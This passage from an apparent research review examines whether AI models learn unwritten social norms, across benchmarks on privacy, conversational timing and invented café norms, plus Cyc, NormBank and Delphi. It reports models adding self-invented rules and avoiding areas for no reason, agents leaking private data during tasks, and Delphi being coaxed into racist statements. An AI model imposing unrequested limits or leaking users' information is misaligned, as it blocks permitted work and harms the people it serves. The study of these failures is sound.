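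An automatic description did not help in the same way. When Rezaei and colleagues replaced the video with another model's detailed description of the scene, GPT-4o's score fell from 39.8 to 21.0 per cent. Part of the drop must come from removing the video, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had both the picture and the description. Still, the contrast supports the suspicion that the descriptions in NormAct helped largely because a person had chosen what to include.

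Examples from similar scenes were more useful. GPT-4o's score rose to 49.2 per cent when the model was given five questions and answers about comparable situations, but only to 41.3 per cent when the five were chosen at random. So written guidance can help a model apply a norm if the guidance fits the situation, and NormAct's database search may not have found guidance that did.

There is also some reason to doubt the human score of 92.4 per cent. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people review the official answers. The reviewers often disagreed with them, mostly because the answers gave too little weight to safety or to coordinating with others. One official answer concerned cleaning up later while somebody was still mowing a lawn. The original researchers had kept questions on which their own checkers agreed, or settled the disagreements themselves, which would make agreement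 look higher than it is among people in general. All their annotators were also from the United States.

Li and colleagues object to multiple choice as well, because people aren't given a list of options in daily life. They had 12 models propose their own actions and give the visible facts and reasons that supported each one. The models often found a plausible action, but they missed other reasonable ones and gave the wrong reasons for the actions they proposed. When two people annotated the same 20 clips, their agreement was 0.81 for the set of reasonable actions and 0.61 for the best one, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. A model that picks a different action from the official one has therefore not necessarily broken a norm.

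EgoNormia falls between asking models about norms and testing whether they follow them when acting. Its questions never name the norm, but they ask for the most appropriate action, which is a broad hint. This kind of hint doubled Gemini 3 Pro's compliance in NormAct.

### Knowing when to speak

A right action at the wrong moment can also break a norm. *AIRIS* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on first-person videos of people interacting, pausing each video at various points to ask what was going on. If the other person's intention was not yet clear, the correct answer was that there was not enough evidence. Models guessed anyway on 26 to 51 per cent of these questions. A robot that guessed like this might act too early, for example by handing someone a coat when he was reaching for the light switch.

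Zhou and colleagues also asked what the camera wearer should do. All the models scored below 14.7 per cent when they had to get the whole reaction right, including whether to act, what kind of action to take, the exact action and, where relevant, the purpose of anything said. These scores are less bad than they sound, because a model that got each of four parts right 62 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right only about 15 per cent of the time (0.62⁴ ≈ 0.15). The premature guesses are better evidence of a social failing.

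Timing matters most in conversation, and it is almost entirely missing from writing. A transcript shows that one person asked a question and another answered, but usually not whether the answer came at once or after an awkward pause. People time their replies by predicting when the speaker will finish and planning what to say while still listening. A chatbot that receives typed messages doesn't have to make this prediction, because the user presses a key to end their turn.

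Developers have also built "full-duplex" models, which listen and talk at the same time. These models have to detect whether a silent user has finished or is only thinking. They also need to recognise backchannels, sounds such as "mm-hm" that show a listener is paying attention and doesn't want to take over.

Even test designers can overlook the norm against talking over someone. One early measure counted a turn as successful if the model said something more than a backchannel such as "uh-huh". *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025) points out that a model could then pass by delivering its entire answer while the user was still talking. A transcript of that conversation would look fine, with a question followed by a complete reply. The newer benchmark also requires the model to stay silent during the user's turn.

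*TurnNat* (2026) instead scores timing by how probable it is according to a program that predicts when each of two speakers will be talking. Nobody has to specify how long a pause should be. The method's weakness is that it measures only a descriptive norm, meaning what people usually do. A long silence before answering a marriage proposal may be unusual and still entirely appropriate, or at least informative.

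In most tests, the model only has to respond to something the user does. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) tests whether models also speak up for other reasons, such as a false statement or a hazard. It compares different triggers in the same context, with the pauses controlled. As the title indicates, the models speak when asked but fail to speak up when they are needed.

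Some of this silence about false statements may be good manners. People generally prefer to let speakers correct their own mistakes, so a listener who points out every slip is tiresome. But manners don't excuse silence about a hazard. Someone who sees a pan catch fire behind a friend would interrupt the friend's story to warn them.

Developers who wanted models to handle timing used recorded speech, as we would expect if the argument from the body is right. But none of these tests shows whether a model could learn timing from text.

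### What a helpful agent passes on

AI agents that read a user's email, search the web and fill in forms encounter norms that are tacit in another way, because the user could easily state them but wouldn't think to. Suppose an employee asks an agent to tell a client that she can't make Thursday's meeting, and her calendar shows that she is seeing a cancer specialist then. She gave the agent access to her calendar, but plainly did not mean for it to tell the client about the specialist.

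The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum uses the term "contextual integrity" for the principle that whether it is acceptable to share information depends on the norms of the setting it came from. A doctor may share a diagnosis with another doctor treating the same patient, but not with the patient's landlord.

PrivacyLens, a test that Yijia Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares what a model judges to be private with what it reveals while doing a task. *Privacy in Action* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a prompt that asked the model to be discreet and to respect the privacy implications of its actions. When asked about the private information, the model classified it as sensitive 98.0 per cent of the time, but it still leaked private details in 33.1 per cent of cases.

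Wang and colleagues then read the cases where the model leaked information and found that its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy, despite the prompt. The planners who ate the bread without thinking of the bowl made a similar omission. A model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it, but here both the leaks and the reasoning suggest that the model seldom considered privacy.

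The 98.0 per cent covers only information that was private, so a model that called everything sensitive would have scored 100. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) deals with this by including cases in which sharing is appropriate, and it also adds pictures. The gap between recognising private information and withholding it remained. One open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, was good at recognising which information it should not share, yet it leaked images in over 90 per cent of the cases where it should have withheld them. GPT-5 leaked something in 60.2 per cent of such cases. It leaked images in 56.9 per cent and text in 20.2 per cent.

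In 59 per cent of the image leaks across the models, the model attached the picture to a message whose text contained no private details. This may be why leaks were so much worse with pictures. Someone describing a photograph has to decide what to mention, but attaching it takes one step and sends everything in it, such as medicine on a shelf behind a birthday cake.

Agents can also reveal more than the user intended without writing a message. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes research on web agents that overshare through what they click on and which pages they visit. For example, an agent booking a hotel might filter the results by wheelchair access because of something it read in the user's email. The user might want that or might consider the information private, and the agent can't tell which from having permission to book hotels. Agents that work in teams can leak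 information in their messages to one another, which the user may never see.

As in NormAct, these results show that models can recognise a norm when asked and still break it while pursuing a goal. But a general reminder seems less reliable here than in NormAct, where it raised compliance from 24.7 to 43.9 per cent. In the repeat of PrivacyLens, the model leaked information in a third of cases despite a reminder. The tests are too different to compare directly, and the repeat includes no figure for the model without the reminder.

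Some researchers have therefore made the privacy check a separate step. Wang and colleagues built a module that explicitly tracks whether each piece of information may go to its recipient. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) does something similar at the planning stage, before the agent acts. Both approaches in effect prompt the model, at the right moment, for a judgment that it can make but doesn't make unprompted.

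An agent that shared nothing would never leak private information, but it would also be useless. MAGPIE, one of the newer tests, includes tasks that an agent may be unable to finish without using such information. To book the right appointment, a doctor's receptionist has to know why the patient is calling, and an agent that refuses to say will not get one. The lost planners similarly avoided interrupting anyone by never asking for what they needed.

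## Can models learn a new group's norms from its reactions?

The planners that left the bowl unwashed broke a norm they could have learned from training. But someone who joins a new team or moves into a care home may encounter norms that exist only in that group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), people identify, adopt and enforce the norms of their local communities from an early age.

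Only an invented norm can show whether a model has the same ability. A model that waits its turn in a simulated bakery may have learned this from the other customers or from its training text, and it behaves the same way in either case. Tan and Ong (2019) had this problem with people in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*. They asked 200 Americans how likely it was that an imaginary place had a norm about littering or returning trays. Many were certain of the norm before they had seen anybody do anything, so it was hard to measure what they learned from watching.

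### Fifty invented norms

NormGym, the test by Li and colleagues, avoids this by using made-up norms. The model controls a newcomer on a grid representing a café, among agents in orange, green or blue shirts. At each step, an agent moves one square or waits. The newcomer has a two-part errand, such as reaching the counter and then leaving by a certain door.

One hidden norm applies to every agent. An agent can break the norm and still complete its move, but a red cross then appears on that agent for one step. If the newcomer breaks the norm, it also loses as many points as the whole errand is worth. There are 50 possible norms in four families.

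| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue runs two squares to the right, then straight back from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts sit top left, green bottom left and blue bottom right |

These are silly rules in Hadfield's sense, and she is one of NormGym's authors.

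The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. The other agents follow a script and obey the norm, except for one that always takes the shortest route. After each step, the model writes down its best guess at the norm. The researchers then keep the last guess fixed and start new episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place such as a bank or a library. They set up all six so that the shortest route breaks the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer completes the errand without breaking the norm. If the errand weren't required, the newcomer could pass by standing still.

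The table shows the percentage of successful episodes in the café.

| Who controlled the newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
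| Best person for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

Four smaller open models succeeded in at most 3.3 per cent of episodes. The three large models did only slightly worse in unfamiliar places, where Claude Opus 5 scored 51.3 per cent, so what they had learned was not tied to the café.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. The planners in NormAct, by contrast, often broke a norm even when their instructions stated it.

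The human score of 88.0 per cent is easy to misread. Fifty people each attempted two norms from a set of 25, which is about four people per norm, and Li and colleagues reported the best performance on each. If every attempt simply succeeded or failed, with the same chance p, the best of four would succeed with probability:

1 − (1 − p)⁴

This reaches 88 per cent when p is only about 41 per cent, so the average person could have done worse than Claude Opus 5. The figure does show that people could solve the tasks, which is all Li and colleagues wanted to check.

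Penalties alone taught very little. Li and colleagues also trained simple programs from scratch, for a million steps on each norm, giving them points for finishing errands and penalties for breaking the norm or colliding. Without the penalties, the programs finished nearly every errand in the café, but with the penalties they waited on about 55 per cent of their steps, and the better of two designs succeeded in 12.7 per cent of episodes. They seem to have learned mainly that moving risked a penalty.

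### 173 moves that nobody punished

The large models' guesses improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, although the newcomers kept breaking norms and being penalised. The guesses improved most after the newcomer broke a norm itself, less after it saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Most people who did the task said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

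In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. It held this guess from step 40 to step 96, even though other agents made 173 such moves in that time and none received a red cross. The model gave up the guess only when it was punished for a move of its own.

An example with trays shows how much a newcomer can learn from each kind of evidence. Suppose that a newcomer to a cafeteria thinks it equally likely that diners are expected to return their trays and that they aren't. If the norm exists, 90 per cent of diners return their trays. If it doesn't, 60 per cent still do, because many people are tidy. When a diner leaves a tray behind, somebody objects 40 per cent of the time if the norm exists and 1 per cent of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the newcomer should update the odds like this:

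odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if the norm exists ÷ chance if it doesn't)

| What the newcomer sees | Chance if the norm exists | Chance if it doesn't | Odds multiplied by | New probability of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diner returns a tray | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| A diner leaves a tray, and somebody objects | 4% | 0.4% | 10 | 91% |
| A diner leaves a tray, and nobody objects | 6% | 39.6% | 0.15 | 13% |

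One objection is far more informative than one returned tray. But objections are rare, whereas diners return trays all day. Six returned trays multiply the odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11, which is slightly more than one objection does. A newcomer who ignored them would have to wait for somebody to get into trouble. (The calculation assumes that the diners decide independently. If they are copying one another, six trays count for less.)

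The people in Tan and Ong's study reasoned roughly this way. They thought a norm was less likely to exist after seeing someone leave a tray or drop litter, and more likely again after a bystander asked the person to clear it up.

Compliance is also stronger evidence of a norm when it takes effort or means giving something up. If the tray rack were at the far end of a large hall, perhaps only 10 per cent of diners would walk there without a norm, and a single returned tray would multiply the odds of a norm by nine. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that make this kind of inference. The agents collect apples, and when one passes up apples in somebody else's territory, a newcomer who sees this has reason to suspect a norm. These agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than programs that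 learn by trial and error from sanctions. However, they chose from a set of possible norms supplied in advance, while a real newcomer also has to think of the right one.

The 173 moves were much stronger evidence than returned trays, because they contradicted the model's guess. If agents had been forbidden to move near other groups, somebody should have been punished for it. Even if the group had punished only one breach in 20, the chance of seeing 173 unpunished breaches would have been 0.95¹⁷³, or about 1 in 7,000. NormGym actually marks every breach, although this wasn't stated in the instructions. A lack of reaction is weaker evidence among people, who often let a breach pass, as many did in Milgram's queues.

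The models may neglect other agents partly because of how NormGym records the past. The model's written memory listed every agent's positions over the last ten steps, but only the newcomer's own penalties. Another agent's red cross appeared only in the picture for that step, so the model had no later record of the cross unless its own reasoning had mentioned it. Adding other agents' penalties to the memory would be an easy way to test how much this matters. The missing record would not fully explain the 173 moves, since the picture at each step showed that the agents moving nearby had no cross.

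Models that don't learn from unpunished behaviour also have trouble discarding rules they have made up. Claude Opus 5 often ended with a guess containing four or more rules. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 43 per cent of these rules as additions that the true norm neither stated nor implied. In one case, Claude Opus 5 described a bent queue correctly but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. The test did not penalise such additions if the newcomer still finished its errand, but a care robot that avoided half the common room for no reason would be a nuisance.

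### Training helped a little

Li and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, using a separate version for each family. The most successful training combined choosing a permitted move with judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. It raised the success rate on the unseen norms from 0.0 to 13.7 per cent, or seven episodes out of 51.

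The model improved much more on the exercises themselves, judging 83.6 per cent of other agents' moves correctly, up from 53.4 per cent before training, which was barely better than chance. Yet in the full test it still hardly changed its guess after watching others. Larger models might benefit more from the same training, but Li and colleagues did not try it on them.

NormGym is easier than real life in several ways. Its norms never change, and its sanctions are immediate and unmistakable, whereas a sanction among people can be slight enough to miss. The instructions also tell the model that a norm may apply, that it should work out the norm, and what a red cross means. But language models have had much more practice with conversation than with coloured figures on a grid, so they might learn norms better from people who talk.

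### Group chats

In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) tested this with simulated group chats. The model plays one member of a chat, and Gemini 3 Flash plays three or four others who share a hidden norm. Nobody tells the model that there is a norm or that it is being tested. The model can send a message, react with an emoji or stay silent. Each chat lasts at most eight rounds.

When the model breaks the norm, the others respond in one of six ways: they point out the breach, make an indirect remark, change the subject, parody what the model wrote, react with something like an eye-roll emoji, or carry on as if it had said nothing. The 14 norms form seven opposing pairs. For example, one group answers bad news with a dark joke and another expects sympathy, so a model that is always sympathetic will fit in with only the second group.

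Six models each took part in 1,000 chats. The table shows how often they backed down within three turns of a sanction, for instance by apologising or changing their tone. The last column relates how many times others demonstrated the norm before the model's first breach to the share of its later actions that were also breaches. A negative number means that more demonstrations went with a smaller share of later breaches.

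| Model | Backed down after a sanction | Correlation of examples with later breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | −0.02 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.01 |

Only the first two correlations clearly differ from zero. Across all the models, naming the breach worked best, with a rate of 80.4 per cent, and parody worked worst, with 61.4 per cent. Jacniacki and Bilski suggest that models often fail to recognise irony as criticism.

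Backing down is weaker evidence of learning than it sounds, because Gemini 3 Flash also judged the chats and one published example makes its judgements look doubtful. In that example, the group was discussing a software fault, and its norm was to answer factual questions in a word or a line. Claude Opus 4.7 answered a yes-or-no question with a 15-word explanation, and a colleague simply moved on to the next job. Gemini counted Claude's next message as a repair, although it was longer than the explanation that had broken the norm.

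The correlation may also have another explanation. If a norm happens to suit a model's habits, the model will tend to first break it late, after many examples, and to break it rarely after that, even if it has learned nothing from the group. Some of the chats began with another member breaking the norm and being sanctioned for it. Comparing these with the other chats would test learning from others more cleanly, but Jacniacki and Bilski do not report this comparison.

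The models' habits affected how well they followed a norm. They complied 99.3 per cent of the time with a norm of informal address, such as using first names, but only 64.3 per cent of the time with a norm of formal address. They also did better in groups that wanted full answers than in groups that wanted short ones. In another published chat, members had to mark their jokes with an emoji or a tag. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no jokes, so it never broke this norm.

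SCENE and NormGym both find that the strongest models adapt to a group to some extent, that smaller ones adapt much less, and that models often adjust after a sanction aimed at them. Their results seem to differ on learning from other people's example. In SCENE, the two leading models committed fewer breaches when others set an example, but in NormGym such examples hardly improved any model's guesses.

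The difference in norms may explain this. Plenty of real groups joke about bad news or keep their answers short, so a model in SCENE has only to recognise which familiar norm applies. That is closer to recall than to learning an arbitrary rule about doors. The examples in a chat are also text, and continuing a text in the same style is what language models learn first. (A later test by Jacniacki, Bilski and a colleague, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, concentrates on learning by example. The model reads a chat in which others demonstrate a local norm, and a final message then invites it to respond.)

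### Copying the norm and everything else

A model that imitates a group's style may copy its norms without distinguishing them from the group's other habits. *Reading the Room* (2026), by Wynn, Satija and colleagues including Hadfield, tests this with invented norms in written discussion. A small model joins two others that are working through difficult exam questions. The other two share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden convention, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". Otherwise they answer "No response."

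Remembering the last ten discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn the convention, even when a version of Claude Sonnet played the newcomer. Messages followed the convention much more often when the researchers added a separate step in which a model studied the group's past messages and edited the newcomer's draft to match. With the best editing model, Gemma 4 31B, messages followed the convention 68.5 per cent of the time on average. Conventions that required adding a symbol were much easier to follow than those that required using a word an exact number of times.

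Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. The editing models copied these too, and the models that followed the norm best copied the habits most. One model's description of the norm correctly included the lightning bolt, but also included a star and the words "side" and "velmish", which were other members' habits.

Copying every habit is sensible when a newcomer can't tell which ones matter and copying has no downside. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a downside by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Gemma 4 31B's compliance and its accuracy on the exam questions both fell by more than half. The researchers infer that the models kept copying and ran out of space. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

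GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a similar test in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms that the model had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model's score stayed perfect for six of the norms. It did worse on the two that banned a particular door, and for one of these it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way.

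GPT-5.6 Sol may be more capable than the models that edited the newcomer's messages. It also had clearer feedback, because a red cross appears immediately after the move that broke the norm, whereas "No response." could be a reaction to anything in a 200-word message.

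## Does writing the norms down close the gap?

If models miss some norms because people don't write them down, one remedy is to pay people to do so. This worked for descriptions of photographs, where people mentioned what they usually leave out when told to. Researchers began trying it for common sense in 1984.

### Typing in common sense

The longest attempt is a database called Cyc. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which Cyc's founder Douglas Lenat co-wrote, describes a team of about 50 people who spent four decades trying to state tens of millions of things that everybody knows. They had to think of each useful statement, write it in a logical language, and check by hand that it was normally true, suitably general and filed under the right context. The method relied on the staff noticing what they took for granted, which people find hard.

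In return they got knowledge that a program could reason with step by step. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) points out that a language model's knowledge, by contrast, is mostly implicit, so it is hard to guarantee when the model will use it. But Cyc was brittle. According to the *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), questions in ordinary language never quite matched its precise concepts, and it had not become a generally useful source of common sense. It is hard to say how far it fell short. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes a complaint that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc.

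### Asking a crowd

Later projects paid online workers to state norms in plain English. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) showed each worker a one-sentence situation and asked for one to five rules of thumb that it brought to mind, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". They told workers to explain the basics, as they would to a five-year-old. The project produced 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations.

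The choice of situations reintroduced some of the reporting bias. About 62,000 were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Another 12,000 came from the advice column Dear Abby, and the remaining 30,000 came from a collection of short stories. Workers therefore mostly stated norms that come to mind when something has gone wrong.

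A model trained on the collection could write sensible rules for situations it had not seen. It was less reliable at writing a rule with a requested property, such as a particular moral theme or strength of social pressure, scoring between 0.28 and 0.91 out of 1 depending on the property.

To build *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) started from behaviour instead of stories. They chose 129 settings, including lifts, and had GPT-3 suggest roles and behaviours for each. American workers then described circumstances in which a behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, drinking coffee is normal for a customer in a café but not for a barista at work or a child in class.

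This method collects the exceptions that people rarely write about, and it yielded 155,000 norms. It also showed that the norms for individual circumstances don't always predict the norm for their combination. For example, people may usually drink soda while they work, and a waiter may drink soda, but a waiter who is busy serving may not.

When other people checked the entries, a majority judged only about half of them fully correct. Ziems and colleagues think many of the disagreements arose because people knew different things. One worker wrote that Cambodians honour their ancestors at Cambodian New Year, and another, who apparently didn't know the custom, marked this as unexpected. In NormAct, giving a planner norms from this database also made little difference, though the search may have picked irrelevant norms.

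### "Do not interrupt"

Better workers would not have solved the whole problem, because a norm has more exceptions than anyone can list. The table shows this for the rule against interrupting. Each row corrects the rule in the row above, then gives a case that the corrected rule gets wrong.

| Rule | Case it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Don't speak while someone else is speaking | A listener says "mm-hm" to show interest |
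| …except to show that you are listening | A pan catches fire behind the speaker |
| …or to warn of danger | The speaker is praising a colleague's surprise party, and the colleague has just walked in |
| …or to prevent some harm that can't wait | A chairman stops a speaker who has run ten minutes over |
| …or if you are chairing the meeting | The speaker is a mother telling a public inquiry how her son died |

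There are more such cases. Old friends often talk over one another and enjoy it. Supplying a word someone is searching for may help, but many people who stutter dislike it. The repairs also introduce terms that need explaining, since a reader has to know what counts as harm and how long it can wait.

NormBank's scheme has 404 features of the surroundings, 928 roles and 578 personal attributes. Choosing one of each gives about 217 million combinations, without counting the different things people might do in each. Most are irrelevant or absurd, but somebody would have to know the norms already to say which ones. Ziems and colleagues, who built NormBank, call a full list of constraints intractable.

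Garfinkel thought that people handle unforeseen cases through what he called an "et cetera" clause, an unspoken understanding, part of any rule or agreement, that it covers such cases too. When one turns up, people treat the answer as something they had agreed on all along. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he described research assistants who classified a psychiatric clinic's records according to written instructions. They kept having to draw on what they already knew about how the clinic worked, which was what the records were supposed to reveal. More detailed instructions would not have ended this, because the assistants would have had to interpret those too.

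In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued more radically that any verbal explanation of a rule can itself be misunderstood. He imagined a pupil who has learned to add two repeatedly and does it correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. He has understood the instruction as we might understand "add two up to 1,000, four up to 2,000, and so on", and he could misunderstand any further explanation in the same way. Wittgenstein still thought that people can follow rules, but that doing so must at some point stop depending on interpretation and rest on training and a shared practice.

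This objection is serious for Cyc, which had only its written statements and methods of inference, but weaker for a language model that is given written norms. If the model has learned from billions of sentences how people usually apply a rule, a short rule may be enough, as it is for a person. Experiments are needed to test whether it has learned this.

### Enough examples

The natural reply to the incompleteness argument is that children never receive a complete list either, but learn to judge new cases from the many they see or hear about. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, took this approach with a language model called Delphi, which they trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from Social Chemistry 101 and related collections.

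Delphi's judgments could change with context. It classified mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but as okay for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere. Without anyone having to write a general rule about phone calls, it also classified ignoring the boss's call during working hours as wrong, unless the employee was in a meeting.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched the workers' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time on examples it had not seen in training. GPT-4, given no examples, matched them 79.5 per cent of the time. The comparison favours Delphi, which was trained on judgements from the same sources and in the same format.

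With only 0.1 per cent of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, Delphi reached 86.9 per cent. The other 99.9 per cent of the written norms added only about six points. So few examples cannot have covered most of the situations in the test. The underlying model had presumably learned most of what it needed from its earlier training on text and common-sense questions, and the examples showed it what kind of answer to give. Examples with some context also taught it more than bare ones. A mixture that included cases like "speaking loudly in a library" produced better results than a set seven times as large that had only cases like "speaking".

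The public soon found situations where Delphi did not generalise as people do. After the Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021, visitors got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, according to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. It approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. It also called becoming a robot bad and becoming a cyborg acceptable, as Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports. Like Wittgenstein's pupil, Delphi had learned from examples, which are enough only if the learner extends them as other people would. A high score on more situations from the same sources as those examples is therefore weak evidence of how a model will judge strange situations.

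Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and visitors later had to accept a set of terms before asking anything. The researchers replaced the model with an improved version, Delphi+. In the 2025 paper they argue that learning from examples should be combined with principles imposed from above, because a crowd's judgements include its prejudices. The principles would serve as a list of rules for checking what the model has learned from cases. The researchers take this combination from the philosopher John Rawls, who came to think that ethics has to work "from both ends".

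Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole approach. Delphi disapproved of drinking soy milk if one is allergic to soy, and of drinking coffee if one is pregnant or a Mormon, so it mixed medical advice and religious rules with morality. They also argue that labelling an action bad amounts to telling people what to do, whatever the model's makers intended, and that an average of opinions cannot replace the debate through which people change their norms. These objections are serious if people use such a model as a moral adviser, but less so if they use it to predict what others will expect at a dinner party, because the average opinion is much of what a guest needs to know.

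They also cite a 2016 study in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they read about them than when they acted in virtual reality. Judgements about sentences may therefore differ from what the same people would accept in person.

### How much of the obvious do people share?

All these projects assume that workers who write down what is obvious will write roughly the same things. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts tested this in 2024 with 4,407 claims that somebody had put forward as self-evident or at least plausible. The claims came from sources such as proverbs, political emails and databases of common sense. Each of 2,046 people said whether they agreed with each of 50 claims and whether they thought most others would.

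Slides by Liu (2024), in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, set out the measure. If p is the share of people who agree with a claim, then:

consensus = 2 × |p − ½|

commonsense score = √(consensus × awareness)

Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's answer. Consensus is zero when people split evenly and 100 per cent when they all agree or all disagree with a statement. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 21 expected most others to agree. That gives a consensus of 73 per cent, an awareness of 95 per cent and a score of 83 per cent.

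Plain factual claims about the physical world scored highest, and claims about society scored lower. Knowledge at Wharton reports that how well a person's answers matched other people's depended little on age, education or politics, but did depend on how good the person was at reading others. Only about 8 per cent of people shared the same views on a quarter of the claims in a sample of 50.

That last figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Suppose that 80 per cent of people agree with each of 12 claims, and that their answers are independent. Then only 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent, will agree with all 12. People can therefore share most of their common sense with most others even if few agree on a long list of claims. Similarly, each entry in a collection of norms may be widely accepted although few people would accept the whole collection, so one would expect disputed entries like those in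 NormBank.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* applied the measure to 35 models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, which answered the same two questions as the people. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, did better than 64.5 per cent of the people, but 25 of the 35 fell below the median person. In the American study of appropriateness ratings, GPT-4.5 beat nearly everyone, but only the models had to predict an average. Even the best model's advantage was much smaller here, where the task was the same for both. The two studies also used different models and material, so comparing them doesn't show how much of GPT-4.5's advantage was due to the task.

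The researchers also treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree. The resulting scores for the claims correlated with the human scores at 0.43 at most, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, which would mean that people were nearly unanimous. The researchers suspect that later training on human preferences is responsible, because it rewards settling on one answer. Such a model could state a norm correctly but put agreement near 100% when a third of people reject it.

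### What reviewers leave out of their reviews

Some norms stay unwritten because stating them would be embarrassing, so asking people about them is unlikely to reveal them. *Language Models Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used models to bring out such norms in peer review, where scientists score one another's papers and explain their scores in writing.

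Bao and colleagues collected scores and comments for 26,731 papers submitted to 45 computer science conferences, and had GPT-4o summarise each paper. They then sampled 5,000 pairs of papers from the same conference with clearly different scores. o3-mini read 50 pairs and proposed five reasons why one paper had scored higher than the other, and GPT-4o checked each reason against all 5,000 pairs. Next, o3-mini read 50 pairs that none of the reasons explained and proposed five more. After four rounds, it had proposed 20 reasons. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly asked o3-mini, without showing it any papers, what makes a paper strong.

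| Weakness of the lower-scoring paper | How often the model named it before seeing papers | Share of pairs it explained |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks theoretical rigour | 92% | 18% |
| Does too little to test robustness | 84% | 28% |
| Doesn't make clear how it fits the related literature | 30% | 65% |
| Requires a lot of background knowledge | 2% | 59% |
| Doesn't connect well with neighbouring fields | 6% | 77% |

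The model listed the official values of science when asked in general terms, but pointed to presentation and context after it was shown the scores. The reviewers' comments resembled the first list more than the second. Reviewers tended to mention the criteria that the model had named most often before seeing papers (a correlation of 0.49), but how often they mentioned a criterion had a correlation of −0.14 with the share of pairs that the criterion explained. What reviewers praised or criticised accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation in their scores. Bao and colleagues conclude that reviewers write about rigour but give higher scores to papers that tell a good story.

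This is plausible, and surveys of reviewers in the social sciences support it, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The models read summaries, which reveal much more about a paper's presentation than about whether its proofs are correct. GPT-4o was less confident when it judged rigour. With only 20 criteria, a correlation of −0.14 could easily be due to chance. The 20 reasons together explained 97 per cent of pairs, but even 20 reasons that each fitted a random 30 per cent of pairs would together explain 99.9 per cent.

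Critics might also say that publishing unwritten criteria helps people game them. Bao and colleagues answer that insiders at elite institutions already know the criteria, so secrecy mainly hurts everyone else.

The study does suggest a way to find norms that people won't state, provided somebody has recorded their decisions. Without the scores, the model gave the respectable answer. Hiring and university admissions leave similar records, but queues and dinner parties don't.

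### Telling a model to work out the rest

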